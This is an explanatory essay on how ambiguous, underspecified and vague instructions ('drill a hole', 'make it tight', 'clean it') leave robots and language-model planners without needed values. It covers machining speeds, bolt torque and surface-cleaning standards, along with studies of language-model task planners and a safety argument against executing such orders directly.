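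Software may also fail to use the information it has. Jiang and colleagues tested small language models as planners for a simulated household robot, using tasks that one such planner had completed when the instructions were clear. They then replaced names with expressions such as "the heated one", which the planner had to work out from earlier dialogue. Success rates fell by 7.4% to 36.9%. In one example, the planner chose a plate instead of the potato. Yet the models could work out such references when prompted to, and they did best when the system rewrote the instruction explicitly before planning. Larger models' success rates may well fall less, but the result suggests that finding the referent should be a separate step.

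Yeke and colleagues gave models photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, with no dialogue history. Some instructions referred to absent objects, or to one of several similar objects without specifying which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld action on only 39.0% of the instructions. Better prompts raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 16.5% to 93.6%, so poor vision cannot explain most of its failures. These figures cover eight kinds of faulty instruction, including physically impossible ones, and do not measure performance on unclear references alone.

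Even a system that uses all its information well will sometimes be unable to work out what an instruction refers to. If a plate with three identical empty holes arrives from another station, the robot's camera and log cannot show which hole should get the screw. The assembly drawing might show this, but if it doesn't, the operator has to specify the hole.

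## Missing quantities and vague standards

"Drill a 6-millimeter hole" and "make the screw tight" both leave a robot without a number it needs, but for different reasons. The drilling order has a clear meaning but is underspecified because it leaves out the depth. The screw order mentions tightness, but "tight" is vague because no sharp boundary separates screws that are tight from those that are not.

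The difference matters when somebody judges the result. A hole 5 millimeters deep is plainly a hole, and so is one 50 millimeters deep, so either would satisfy the words of the order. A screw at half its usual torque may be neither clearly tight nor clearly loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such borderline cases as a general hallmark of vagueness. (It also notes that cognitive linguists often call underspecified words "vague", which can make the literature confusing.)

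Choosing the right sense of a word does not supply a missing quantity or make a vague standard precise. A program could correctly interpret "tight" as firmly fastened rather than close-fitting and still have no torque value. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* describes vagueness as uncertainty about the actual meaning of a term. A list of dictionary senses does not remove that uncertainty.

Software can detect that an order omitted a depth because the parameter is empty, but a vague word may leave no sign that a value was missing. If a language model makes up a value of 10 newton-meters for "tight", the finished command looks the same as one in which the operator specified that torque.

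A check for empty parameters also finds only the gaps that a programmer foresaw. The pancake-flipping robot that Kirk and colleagues describe must choose a utensil, where to hold it, and which part to put under the pancake. Their entry for "flipping" lists two roles, the thing that moves and the instrument. A program that checked only those two would not detect a missing grip position.

### What "drill a hole" leaves open

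| Missing value | Example of the choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | For an M6 screw (6 mm across the thread), about 5 mm if the plate will hold the thread, 6.6 mm if the screw passes through | Which bit to use |
| Through or blind | Out the other side, or ending inside the metal | Whether the bit can hit something under the plate |
| Depth of a blind hole | 10 mm or 20 mm | Where to stop, and sometimes the speed |
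| Tolerance | Within 0.1 mm or within 0.01 mm | Whether drilling alone is accurate enough |
| Material | Aluminum or stainless steel | Speed, feed and type of bit |
| Speed | 800 or 4,240 revolutions per minute | Heat and wear at the cutting edge |
| Feed | 0.05 or 0.15 mm per revolution | Load on the cutting edge |
| Coolant | A steady flood, oil by hand or none | How far to reduce speed and feed |

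These values depend on one another, so a robot can't fill them in one at a time. A tight tolerance can even add a step. The University of Toronto's *Introduction to Machining* (2016) explains that a reamer, a tool for finishing holes, achieves much tighter tolerances than a drill but can only enlarge an existing hole slightly. Without the tolerance, a robot can't determine whether to ream a hole after drilling it.

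Speed depends on the material and the diameter. Tool suppliers publish a cutting speed, which is how fast the outer edge of the bit moves against the metal. To convert it into revolutions per minute, a machinist divides by the circumference of the bit:

n = 1000v / (πd)

Here n is the number of revolutions per minute, v is the cutting speed in meters per minute, d is the diameter in millimeters, and the 1000 converts meters to millimeters. With a 6 mm bit, a cutting speed of 80 meters per minute gives about 4,240 revolutions per minute, and 15 meters per minute gives about 800.

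The higher speed suits many aluminum alloys, and the lower one suits some stainless steels. For bits made of high-speed steel, the most common kind, the University of Toronto recommends 42 to 90 meters per minute in aluminum alloys and 8 to 15 in austenitic stainless steel, a widely used family. The machine-tool maker Haas gives 45 to 65 for wrought aluminum, so 80 would be too fast, and 10 to 15 for austenitic stainless steel.

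Telling a robot that a part is "stainless steel" doesn't give it enough information to choose a drilling speed. The University of Florida's *Drilling Speeds and Feeds* recommends about 12 meters per minute for stainless steel that is easy to machine, but only 6 for the kind that hardens as the tool cuts it. A 6 mm bit should therefore turn at about 640 revolutions per minute in the first kind and 320 in the second.

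Drilling too fast is a more serious mistake than drilling too slowly. At 4,240 revolutions per minute in stainless steel, the edge of the bit moves more than five times as fast as it should. The University of Florida warns that running a tool too fast wears it out early or breaks it, whereas running it too slowly only lowers productivity. With a feed of 0.1 mm per revolution, drilling through a 12 mm aluminum plate takes about 1.7 seconds at the higher speed and 9 seconds at the lower one. The slower speed is therefore a sensible default for a single hole when the metal is unknown, but it would be worth identifying the metal before drilling thousands.

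Depth, however, has no safe direction of error. A blind hole that is too shallow stops the screw before its head reaches the plate, and one that is too deep may break into whatever lies below. Depth also affects drilling speed. The University of Florida recommends reducing speed and feed by up to half in holes deeper than three times the diameter (18 mm for a 6 mm bit), because chips collect and coolant doesn't reach the tip.

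Ordinary good practice can also be wrong for a particular metal. Making a small mark to guide the drill bit often helps, but the manual for Optimum Maschinen's *Optimum Optimill Mh25V* milling machine advises against doing this to stainless steel because it compacts the metal and quickly blunts the drill.

A classroom exercise from the University of Toronto comes much closer to a complete order. It specifies a quarter-inch through hole in one-inch plain carbon steel with a Brinell hardness of 300, drilled with a high-speed-steel bit. From this the student can calculate a speed of 560 revolutions per minute and look up a range of feeds. The exercise leaves out the position, tolerance and coolant, which aren't needed for the calculation, but a robot would need them to drill the hole.

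### What "tight" hides

A tightened screw stretches slightly, and its tension clamps the parts together. This clamping force is what the designer cares about, but it is hard to measure directly, so assembly workers usually control the torque, or turning effort. A simple formula relates the two:

T = KFd

T is the torque in newton-meters, F is the clamping force in newtons and d is the diameter of the screw in meters. K, the nut factor, accounts mainly for friction in the threads and under the head. For an M6 bolt with K = 0.2 and a clamping force of 9 kilonewtons (kN):

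T = 0.2 × 9,000 × 0.006 = 10.8 N·m

An operator who says "tighten it to 10.8 newton-meters" has replaced a vague word with a number, but the number assumes a certain amount of friction. Chambers (1995), in *Preloaded Joint Analysis Methodology for Space Flight Systems*, suggests a nut factor of about 0.2 for unlubricated fasteners and 0.11 to 0.15 for lubricated ones. Less friction means that more of the same torque goes into stretching the bolt:

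| Condition of the bolt | K | Clamping force at 10.8 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Unlubricated | 0.20 | 9.0 kN |
| Lubricated, upper end of the range | 0.15 | 12.0 kN |
| Lubricated, the value used below | 0.12 | 15.0 kN |
| Lubricated, lower end of the range | 0.11 | 16.4 kN |

Whether 15 kN is too much depends on the bolt. Its proof load is the tension it must withstand without permanent stretching. Optimas' *ISO Metric Pitch Thread Proof Loads* lists 11.6 kN for an M6 bolt of strength class 8.8, 13.1 kN for class 9.8 and 16.7 kN for class 10.9. Oil would therefore raise the tension in a class 8.8 bolt from 78% of its proof load to 29% above it, with no change in the order or the torque reading. The same mistake would leave a class 10.9 bolt below its proof load. With K = 0.12, the torque needed for 9 kN is about 6.5 N·m.

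Even for a bolt known to be oiled or dry, a torque value sets the clamping force only approximately. NASA's standard for spacecraft fasteners (2021) describes torque control as the cheapest of the common methods and the least accurate. The clamping force also depends on where the lubricant is applied, for example under the head only or under both the head and the nut. For joints that still work if the parts separate, designers without full statistical tests must assume that the clamping force varies by at least 25% with lubricant and 35% without it. For the dry bolt above, a 35% variation gives a range of roughly 5.9 to 12.2 kN, and the top of that range exceeds the proof load of a class 8.8 bolt.

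A robot with an accurate torque sensor could follow a stated torque exactly and still fail to produce the force the designer wanted. Barrett (1990), in *Fastener Torque*, calls finding the proper torque "the biggest problem in fastener installation". Measuring how far the bolt turns or stretches gives better control but takes more work.

### When a loose standard is enough

Not every joint needs a number. In steel buildings, "snug tight" has a published definition, which the Research Council on Structural Connections' *Specification for Structural Joints Using High-Strength Bolts* (2020) sets out. The steel layers must be in firm contact, and each bolt must be at least as tight as one of three methods would make it. A worker can give the bolt a few blows with an impact wrench, turn it with another suitable wrench until it resists, or pull on a spud wrench with "the full effort of an ironworker".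 (A spud wrench has a long, tapered handle for lining up holes.)

The definition doesn't specify a torque or force, and ironworkers differ in strength. Carter and Schlafly (2016) explain in *What Is Snug, Anyway?* that the omission is deliberate. In most joints under steady loads, the exact tension in the bolts doesn't matter as long as the layers sit solidly against each other. Firm contact means that tightening one bolt further should not loosen its neighbor. A robot could check that, but it has no equivalent of an ironworker's full effort.

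Other joints do need a set tension, including many that support running machinery or carry loads that reverse direction. "Tight" can therefore stay fairly vague for some joints but needs a measured value for others, and a robot can't tell from the word alone which kind the operator means.

Even specialists have struggled to define "snug" for bolted joints. In the 2014 edition of the *Specification for Structural Joints Using High-Strength Bolts*, the Research Council on Structural Connections returned to its 2004 definition because of problems with a tightening method that starts from the snug condition. The council's minutes (2016) then record a ballot on a new wording, with 40 votes in favor, 10 against and 7 abstentions. Six of the opponents withdrew their votes after a redraft. Given this difficulty, a robot's software is unlikely to extract a reliable limit from the word "tight" alone.

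### Clean enough for what?

An instruction to "clean" a surface specifies neither the actions to take nor how clean the surface must be, which depends on what will be done to it next. Even a robot that can brush, blast and wipe needs a standard for choosing between these methods and deciding when to stop.

For painting steel, ISO's *Preparation of steel substrates before application of paints and related products* (1988) provides a scale of grades. Letters name the method, with "Sa" for blasting with abrasive and "St" for hand or power tools, and a number gives the degree of cleaning:

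| Grade | What may remain after blasting |
|---|---|
| Sa 1 | Rust, old paint and mill scale (the oxide left by hot rolling) that stick firmly |
| Sa 2 | A smaller amount of the same, still firmly attached |
| Sa 2½ | Only slight stains, as spots or stripes |
| Sa 3 | Nothing visible, and the metal has a uniform color |

All four grades rule out visible oil, grease and dirt. An inspector compares the steel with photographs in good light and records the nearest grade. ISO's 2007 edition keeps this combination of words and photographs. The grades make "clean" less vague, but two inspectors could still disagree about a "slight" stain. ISO also leaves the choice of grade to other documents, so a robot couldn't determine from the standard alone whether a particular plate needs Sa 2 or Sa 3.

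An American blast-cleaning grade called "near-white" allows stains on no more than 5% of each area of roughly 3 by 3 inches, according to Diamond Vogel's *SSPC-SP 10/NACE No. 2, Near-White Blast Cleaning*. Software could measure that from a photograph, but someone would first have to decide how faint a shadow counts as a stain.

But a camera can't detect all contamination. ISO warns that steel that looks clean may still carry soluble salts, which need separate tests if the paint will be exposed to severe conditions such as immersion in water. Dry blasting doesn't remove these salts completely, so ISO recommends wet blasting.

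Bonding metal with adhesive requires a different kind of cleanliness. *Suggested Surface Preparation Procedures Prior to Bonding of Metal Faying Surfaces* describes a treatment for aluminum that starts with an organic solvent to remove grease. A worker then puts the part in a hot acid bath for 10 minutes, rinses it with purified water and checks that the water runs off in a continuous sheet. *MIL-STD-186F (MI)*, an American military standard, adds a measurable test in which a drop of water should spread until its edge meets the metal at an angle of 10 degrees or less. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, recommends handling the parts as little as possible and only with clean, lint-free gloves. A robot with an oily gripper could contaminate a surface it had prepared perfectly.

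Inspection changes the requirements again. Before measuring a hole, a worker needs to remove chips and cutting fluid that would affect the gauge. Before looking for fine cracks with a penetrating dye, the worker also needs to clean out the cracks themselves, usually with solvent. Blasting, which suits painting, would be a poor choice here because it can smear metal over the cracks and hide them. Yet the worker might be told only to "clean the plate" for either job.

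The purpose also determines how hard the robot should press. Removing rust requires enough force to scrape or wear away material, while wiping a finished aluminum surface needs light pressure and a solvent that won't damage it.

In "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in", the cleaning can change the screw's clamping force. Suppose a work instruction gives 6.5 N·m for a lubricated M6 screw, to produce a clamping force of 9 kN. If the robot cleans the hole and the screw with a solvent that strips the oil, K may rise from 0.12 to 0.2, and the same torque will produce only about 5.4 kN. For this reason, NASA's tests of torque and clamping force must use the same cleaning and lubrication as the real assembly.

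### Drawings and work instructions

Factories normally keep these values in documents. An engineering drawing gives the shape of the finished part, its material and its tolerances. For each hole it has a callout, a short note with an arrow, such as:

4X ⌀6 H7 ↧12

This line specifies four holes, each 6 mm in diameter and 12 mm deep. "H7" is a tolerance class, which at this size allows a diameter between 6.000 and 6.012 mm, so a machinist would usually drill slightly undersize and then ream. "THRU" in place of a depth would mean a through hole. The line therefore specifies half the items in the drilling table above.

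Drawings usually specify the result and leave the method to the workshop. Speed, feed and coolant come from a process sheet, a machining program or the tool supplier's tables. A work instruction describes the assembly steps and should state conditions as well as numbers, for example "M6, class 8.8, threads dry, 10.8 ± 0.5 N·m". For cleaning, it can name the solvent, the method and the test the surface must pass.

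Standards also assign responsibility for supplying a value. The Research Council on Structural Connections requires the engineer in charge to state the strength group of the bolts, the type of steel and the type of joint. If nobody specifies which of two steel types to use, the Council's commentary allows the manufacturer to supply either. Buyers can read this default in advance, unlike a distance that a language model makes up while writing a program.

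In planned production, a short instruction is generally complete when the right documents come with it. The operator only has to select a task, and the documents supply the values. "Drill the holes to the drawing" is a good order for a machinist, and repeating every dimension aloud would create new chances to say or hear one wrongly.

Looking up a missing dimension in a drawing works only if the software can find the current revision, match "the hole" to one of its callouts and work out how the plate on the table lies relative to the drawing. If the operator says "ten deep" and the callout gives 12 mm, the software also needs a rule for resolving the conflict. The operator may know about a late design change or may have misremembered, so asking is safer than always trusting one or the other.

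Documents also describe conditions that may not hold at the machine. A work instruction can specify dry threads, but the screws brought to the machine may be oiled. Some documents contain vague standards of their own, such as "remove sharp edges" or "wipe clean", which experienced workers interpret from habit. Attaching such a document to the order still doesn't give the robot a specific limit.

Drawings are least likely to supply missing dimensions for the jobs that make spoken instructions attractive, such as repairs, trial parts and last-minute changes. If an operator points beside an existing hole and says "put another one there", the drawing gives no dimensions for the new hole. The robot could copy the diameter and depth of the existing hole, as a human colleague might, and this would often be right. But if a coolant channel runs under the new position, drilling to a depth that was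 safe a few centimeters away will pierce the channel wall.

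## Task names that stand for many actions

"Clean the surface" can be a clear instruction and still be abstract, because it names a result without the actions that achieve it. Even if only one surface is in view and a work instruction states exactly how clean it has to be, the robot needs another source to determine which tool and movements to use.

When an instruction omits a quantity, such as the depth of a hole, the machine already has an action and lacks only a value for it. An abstract instruction such as "clean the surface" doesn't specify the action, and until someone chooses one, nobody can list the missing values. Wiping a plate requires a cloth, a path and a pressure, while blowing it clean requires a nozzle, a distance and a flow of air.

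An instruction can give exact numbers and still leave out actions. For example, "Drill a hole 5 millimeters wide and 12 deep at the center of the plate, at 800 revolutions per minute" specifies the hole's size and position and the drill's speed, but omits clamping the plate, fetching the bit, and pulling the drill back now and then to clear the chips.

### From goal to motion

The instruction "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in" belongs to a job that engineers can describe at four levels:

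| Level | What it contains | In this job |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the operator wants | Perhaps a cover held firmly to the plate |
| Steps | The tasks that lead to the goal | Drill, clean, insert the screw |
| Skills | Reusable actions that carry out a step | For cleaning: fetch the air nozzle, hold it over the hole, blow, put it back |
| Motions | What the motors do | Joint positions and speeds, updated many times a second |

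The operator has named only the steps. The instruction omits the actions that make up each step, as one would expect, but it also omits the goal, which can change what steps are needed. If the screw is meant to hold a cover, the robot has to put the cover in place before inserting the screw.

Even "drill a hole" may stand for several machining operations. *MillBill* (2026) presents planning software for milling machines that starts from the usual workshop order for making holes: spot drilling (a shallow start that guides the bit), drilling, chamfering or countersinking the edge, reaming or boring, tapping, and finally deburring. Few holes need all of these. The software adds a thread-cutting operation if the drawing's notes call for a thread.

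The operator's instruction doesn't mention cutting a thread, which the job may require. An ordinary M6 machine screw won't go into a smooth 5-millimeter hole. Somebody has to cut a thread first, unless the screw cuts its own or the hole is wide enough for the screw to pass through to a nut. If the job needs a thread, a robot that drilled and cleaned the hole and then tried to drive the screw would fail, even though it followed every step the operator named in the right order.

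People also disagree about where one action ends and the next begins. Yu, Kamat and Menassa (2025), in *Generalizable Skill Learning for Construction Robots with Crowdsourced Natural Language Instructions*, collected 35 sets of basic robot actions from earlier research. In one set, "pick up" includes moving to the object, closing the gripper and drawing back. Another set leaves out moving to the object. A robot that uses the second set to run a plan written for the first could close its gripper on empty air. "Place" causes a similar problem because people usually mean it to include letting go, which a robot may need as a separate command.

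Yu and colleagues address this by defining each action by the state of the object before and after it. "Pick up" ends with the center of the object at the center of the gripper, and the next action has to start from there. This method could expose a missing step in the drilling job. If drilling ends with chips in the hole and inserting a screw has to start with a clear hole, a step that clears the hole must come between them.

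The method works only as well as the states that people write down. In the same set of definitions, "install" ends when the center of the object coincides with the center of its target. By that standard, a sheet of drywall counts as installed before anyone nails it up. Yu and colleagues listed nailing as a separate action, and in their trial the robot held the panel in place and called a person to nail it.

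The actions that a task name stands for can also differ between two production lines in the same factory. *IMR-LLM* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks "polishing" down into photographing the workpiece, finding its edge, computing a path, moving to the start of the path, polishing along it and returning. A robot that carries the camera has to move it into position before taking the photograph, but if the camera hangs from a bracket above the robot, the robot doesn't have to move.

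### Conditions that nobody mentions

A precondition is something that must be true before an action can succeed. Experienced workers check most preconditions from habit and hardly ever say them aloud. For the drilling job, with the thread included, they look roughly like this:

| Step | What must be true first | What the step leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | A clamp holds the plate, the right bit is in the drill, and nothing fragile lies underneath | A hole, loose chips and a sharp burr at the edge |
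| Cut the thread | The hole has the right diameter for that thread | A thread and more chips |
| Clean | The drill has stopped turning and is out of the way | A clear hole, possibly stripped of oil |
| Insert the screw | The thread matches the screw, and the hole is empty and free of chips | A fastened joint, if the torque was right |

A chip at the bottom of a blind hole can stop the screw before its head reaches the plate. A chip in the thread adds friction, so the driver may reach its set torque while the screw applies little clamping force.

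The operator conveys this condition by saying "clean it" before "put a screw in", but doesn't state the reason for it. A robot given only the order of the steps can't work out that it needs to clean again if it cuts a thread after the first cleaning, or judge whether the cleaning was good enough for the screw.

Preconditions also depend on how objects are arranged on the table. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution*, studied a robot that puts pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. The basic plan is to locate a part, pick it up and insert it, but sometimes the robot must first let go of something it is already holding, remove an object lying on top of the part, or turn the peg to match a rotated hole. An operator who says "put the peg in the hole" is unlikely to think of mentioning these extra steps.

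The order of actions that a task name leaves unstated doesn't always matter. In *AssemPlanner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), assembling one pressure-reducing valve takes 12 operations that last almost 19 minutes in total. Four of them don't depend on any other operation, so any of the four could come first. But operation 11, for example, has to wait for operations 9 and 10.

Software can separate the fixed parts of an assembly order from the free ones. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for printed assembly manuals. The program repeatedly lists the parts that could come next, given those already in place. If there is only one, the order is forced, but if there are several, the program picks one and flags the choice for a human reviewer, who must settle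 every flag before the program will release the manual. The idea suits robots well because people can see where the program guessed. The evidence for it is slight, though. D'Souza and colleagues tested the program on a single six-part product whose recorded constraints allowed only one order, so it never had a free choice to flag.

### An early attempt to fill in the actions

In 2016, Liu and Zhang made one of the more complete attempts to turn abstract instructions into plans that a robot could run. Their method predates large language models and would be built differently now. Their work is still useful because they measured how much people leave out of instructions and stated what they counted as an executable plan.

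They first collected examples of how people give orders. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, they recruited 800 volunteers, who wrote 2,400 sets of instructions for drilling a hole, cleaning a spot and installing a screw. These contained about 4,100 relevant sentences. Some questions asked for step-by-step instructions, while others asked about the method's five requirements for each step: precondition, location, sequence of actions, tool and human requirement. For example, the responses included "no hole exists" as a precondition for drilling, and working slowly or precisely as a human requirement.

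Liu and Zhang then used a support vector machine to recognize the steps in a new instruction. This is a program that learns a boundary between classes of examples, placed as far as possible from the examples on each side. It used keywords, grammar, neighboring nouns and the steps before and after.

The researchers labeled only 50 sentences by hand to start the classifier. It then labeled 4,000 more, one at a time, and retrained on its own answers. This saves a lot of work, but an early mistake can become training data. They labeled another 50 sentences to track its accuracy.

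Recognizing the steps does not show whether they form a sensible plan, so a second component scored the whole sequence. Two expert volunteers wrote nine rules. Three concern whether drilling, cleaning or installing is feasible, and six concern whether the robot can go from one of these to another. A Markov logic network, which is a set of logical rules with weights attached, combined them:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x))

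Here x is a possible situation, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of times x satisfies that rule. Z makes the probabilities of all possible situations add up to 1. In this system each rule counts once or not at all, so the best plan is the one whose satisfied rules have the largest total weight.

The weights allow for people doing the same job in different ways. Some clean a surface before drilling and some afterwards, and a strict set of rules would reject one of these orders. With weights, an unusual order lowers a plan's score but doesn't necessarily rule it out. The five kinds of parameter, however, remained strict requirements.

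A plan needed a score above 0.5 to pass. If it failed or lacked a parameter, the software filled in what it could from the entries it had collected and checked the plan again. It notified the operator only if the plan still failed.

For the test, 20 new volunteers each described three tasks to the Baxter robot in a laboratory with a drill, a brush and a screwdriver. Liu and Zhang compared their method with literal interpretation, which used only what the volunteers had said. Precision is the share of the software's answers that were right, and recall is the share of all the right answers that it found.

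| Measure | Literal interpretation | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task, precision | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Type of task, recall | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Parameters the speaker mentioned, recall | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Executable drilling plans | 0% | 100% |
| Executable cleaning plans | 0% | 92% |
| Executable installation plans | 8% | 92% |
| Executable plans, average | 3% | 95% |

Literal interpretation found 83% of the parameters that people mentioned (third row), yet almost none of its plans were complete (last row). The plans failed mainly because the volunteers hadn't said most of what the robot needed, even though the tasks were short and familiar, rather than because the volunteers were misunderstood.

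Literal interpretation also misclassified the kind of job an instruction described. It treated "drill, then clean" as a cleaning task, and three out of four tasks it labeled as cleaning were something else (a precision of 0.25). The same word is used whether cleaning is the purpose of a job or only one part of it.

### What counted as executable

A plan counted as executable if the required entries were present and the score passed. The full method fills in missing entries, so it was bound to do well on a test that checks for them. The jump from 3% to 95% therefore shows that the software could nearly always fill in the required entries, but not that those entries were right.

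It also does not show that the robot did the work properly. Liu and Zhang state that the Baxter carried out the tasks, but they report no physical success rate. They give no count of holes in the right place, clean surfaces or properly seated screws, and no record of damage or dangerous movements.

The form had large gaps. The collected entries for drilling give no diameter or depth, and the only speed is "slowly". A drilling plan could therefore be complete without specifying what hole to make. The entries for installing a screw include the precondition that the hole has an appropriate size, but nothing in the drilling entries could ensure this. This probably did no harm in a laboratory with one drill and a few prepared spots, because the equipment determined the missing values in advance. In a workshop with forty drill bits, the same software would have accepted the same incomplete plans.

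Some entries only moved a vague word into the plan. For example, "firmly" appears as a human requirement for installing a screw, which fills the blank but doesn't specify the torque the robot should apply.

The scoring rule raises a different concern. Liu and Zhang illustrate it with a plan to drill and then clean, which depends on three conditions: drilling is feasible, cleaning is feasible, and the robot can go from one to the other. Each condition contributes 0.3:

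0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9

The paper states that the task is executable only when all three conditions hold. But any two of them add up to 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so a plan could pass with one condition unmet. This is an inference from the published figures, and the paper reports no such case. The separate check for missing parameters would stop a drilling or cleaning step with an empty entry. It might not stop a plan in which both steps were complete but the robot couldn't get from one to the other, for example because the bit had jammed in the hole.

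Raising the threshold to 0.8 would block the example, but it would also reject harmless variations in order, which the weights were meant to permit. A different threshold would not fully solve the problem because a single total combines optional conditions with required ones. Cleaning the surface before drilling is often optional, but a hole must exist before a screw is inserted.

The software's weights may not be a reliable guide to this distinction because of how they were learned. Training used what people had written to find the weights that best separated drilling, cleaning and installing, so a rule could receive a high weight because it was typical of one task and rare in the others. Training used no data on outcomes such as finished holes or stuck screws. For a drilling task, the rule that drilling is feasible received a weight of only 0.243, while the weights of all the rules add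 up to about 1. A total of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the job has a 90% chance of succeeding.

One of the paper's examples shows how a plan can include every requested action but put them in a questionable order. A volunteer said, "please drill a hole at the middle, install a screw. Keep the surface clean." The software turned this into three steps: drill, install, clean. But "keep" describes a condition that should hold throughout the work, and the plan leaves the drilling chips in place until the screw is in. That may be fine for a decorative screw in a wooden board, but in a threaded metal hole, the chips would need to be cleared before the screw is installed.

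The experiment is still good evidence that spoken words alone rarely contain a whole plan, and that software with knowledge of a few tasks can identify which one a person means. It does not measure how often such a plan produces a good part.

### How much current language models supply

Large language models have made part of this method obsolete. They were trained on many descriptions of drilling, cleaning and assembly, so nobody needs to collect 2,400 instructions to teach them that a screw needs a hole. When asked for the steps of a task, they immediately produce a plausible list. Zhang and colleagues warn in their review that such a list can sound reasonable while ignoring how the process works, for instance by using a part before the operation that produces it.

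Recent industrial tests suggest that models are good at dividing a task into subtasks but less reliable at turning those subtasks into a complete plan. In the AssemPlanner tests, Zhang and colleagues gave their system two worked examples and then asked it to plan assembly jobs described in ordinary language. It divided jobs into subtasks with more than 96% accuracy, but its accuracy on full plans was just over 68%. The system looked up the assembly procedure in a database of operations, parts and tools that the researchers had built from process documents, so most of the procedural knowledge came from there rather than from the model's memory.

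Su and colleagues tested the ordering of steps separately, using 50 simulated tasks based on real production lines. They compared three ways of using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024: having it write out the order for the whole job, list which operations depended on which, or give only the order of work on each workpiece and leave the rest to a scheduling program. A plan succeeded if the program completed every operation on a schedule as fast as the experts' schedule.

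| What set the overall order | One robot | Up to 3 robots | Up to 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model, directly | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Dependencies listed by the language model | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| A scheduling program | 90% | 87% | 68% |

The choice made no difference with one robot, which suggests that the model could order the steps well enough. It failed when several workpieces had to share the same robots and machines. Only 8% of those programs would run at all, so slow schedules don't fully explain the 0%. A newer model would probably do better, but there's little reason to use a language model for scheduling when ordinary software can do it.

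The unstated conditions are harder for models than the named steps. Li and colleagues normally let the language model plan only the three basic actions and used a separate small program to add supporting ones, such as removing an obstacle. The first plan was valid for 91% of the pairs of parts in that setup, but for only 37% when the model had to supply the supporting actions too. The model could usually correct its errors after a simulated check identified them, and nearly all pairs had a valid plan in the end. Its main fault was adding unnecessary actions rather than omitting necessary ones, and each extra movement increases the risk of a collision.

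The same study compared complete planners on 100 photographed scenes. A planner that relied mainly on a language model produced an executable sequence in 54 of them, but in only one of the 23 scenes where one assembly got in the way of another. The full system, which checks preconditions and works out the order with explicit rules, succeeded in 97 scenes. A traditional planner with no language model succeeded in 65 but failed in all 23 of the difficult ones, so explicit rules were not enough unless they covered the right conditions.

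Li and colleagues also counted results on a physical robot, which the 2016 study had not done. The robot completed all 30 trials in scenes without interference and 27 of 30 in scenes with it. The plans were valid in all three failures. In two, a part jammed during insertion. In the third, the robot lifted away an obstructing part, which made the piece underneath topple its neighbor. The trials used pegs and gears in a laboratory, but they give a rough idea of how often an executable plan still fails to finish the job, even when the system has force sensing.

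In a small test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted the next construction action correctly every time, and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini never did. Despite the perfect score, the researchers had a person approve the sequence before the robot moved. A factory that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy or speed shouldn't assume that the model has the procedural knowledge of a large one.

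The strongest models of late 2026 do much better. In the *MillBill* tests, GPT-6 Astra received digital models of 100 parts and wrote complete machining programs, including the tool movements. In simulation, an average of 94.3% of each part's surface was within 0.1 millimeters of the design. The software's standard workshop procedure reached 97.0% without a language model, and 97.4% when a much smaller language model revised it. The same small model scored 7.9% when it wrote the programs by itself, which was worse than leaving the metal uncut.

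These results come from exact digital designs, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would handle a spoken order. They do suggest that for routine machining, a written procedure supplies most of the detail that an abstract task name leaves out, and that even a modest model can adapt the procedure. Repairs and one-off jobs often have no such procedure, so the robot depends much more on what the model can work out.

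A program can also get a high surface score while missing an action. For example, a plate measuring 200 by 100 by 12 millimeters may already be cut to size and need one 6-millimeter hole through it. The wall of the hole is about 0.5% of the finished part's surface. A program that never drilled the hole would run without an error and score about 99.5%.

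## How a wrong interpretation becomes dangerous

If software misinterprets an instruction, a hole could break into a coolant channel, or a drill could start while somebody is changing the bit. Either is more serious than a missing hole, which a worker at the next station will probably notice.

The safety argument against direct execution has four premises:

1. An instruction fits several executions.
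2. A direct executor picks one of them without showing that it made a choice.
3. Some of those executions do harm.
4. Nothing later reliably stops the harmful ones.

The conclusion is that direct execution is unsafe. As it stands, the argument shows only that harm is possible, which is also true of a hand drill. How much it matters depends on how often harm would happen, and a simple product gives the expected number of harmful outcomes:

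H = N × r × w × h × u

N is the number of instructions, and r is the share that make the machine move. Of those movements, w is the share that the speaker did not intend. Of the unintended movements, h is the share that would do harm if nothing intervened, and u is the share of the harmful ones that no safeguard stops. If any of these shares is close to zero, H is small.

Most workshop instructions can be carried out in several ways, except in robot cells where the equipment determines nearly everything in advance. These ways may all be acceptable. For example, it doesn't matter which of forty identical screws the robot picks up.

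### Machines that stop and machines that guess

The main objection to the argument is that a machine missing a value may not run at all. If a drilling skill has an empty depth parameter, the software reports an error, the operator supplies the number, and the job starts a minute late. In Liu and Zhang's test, literal interpretation produced executable plans for only 3% of tasks, so a robot that relied on it would have stood still for nearly all of them.

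An ambiguous instruction becomes dangerous when the software fills in missing details with a guess or a default. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a robot's movements are not what the speaker intended. Out of 100 instructions, a system that can act on 3 would make 0.15 wrong movements on average, and one that can act on 95 would make 4.75. The second system's error rate per movement would have to be about 32 times lower to match the first system's total. A better interpreter can therefore make a workshop more dangerous, because the robot moves in cases where it would otherwise have stopped harmlessly.

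This comparison slightly favors the rigid machine because it leaves out that the fluent system would do about 90 jobs correctly instead of about 3. Somebody has to do the jobs that the rigid machine rejects, perhaps with a hand drill, and that work has its own risks.

Direct executors are also poorly suited to detecting a missing value. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that take an instruction as input and directly output low-level commands such as joint torques. Such a controller has no depth field to leave empty. It can output torques for "drill a hole" just as it can for "drill a hole 12 millimeters deep", so it will hold still when the depth is missing only if its designers trained it to or added a separate check. The paper lists better handling of ambiguous language among the field's safety needs.

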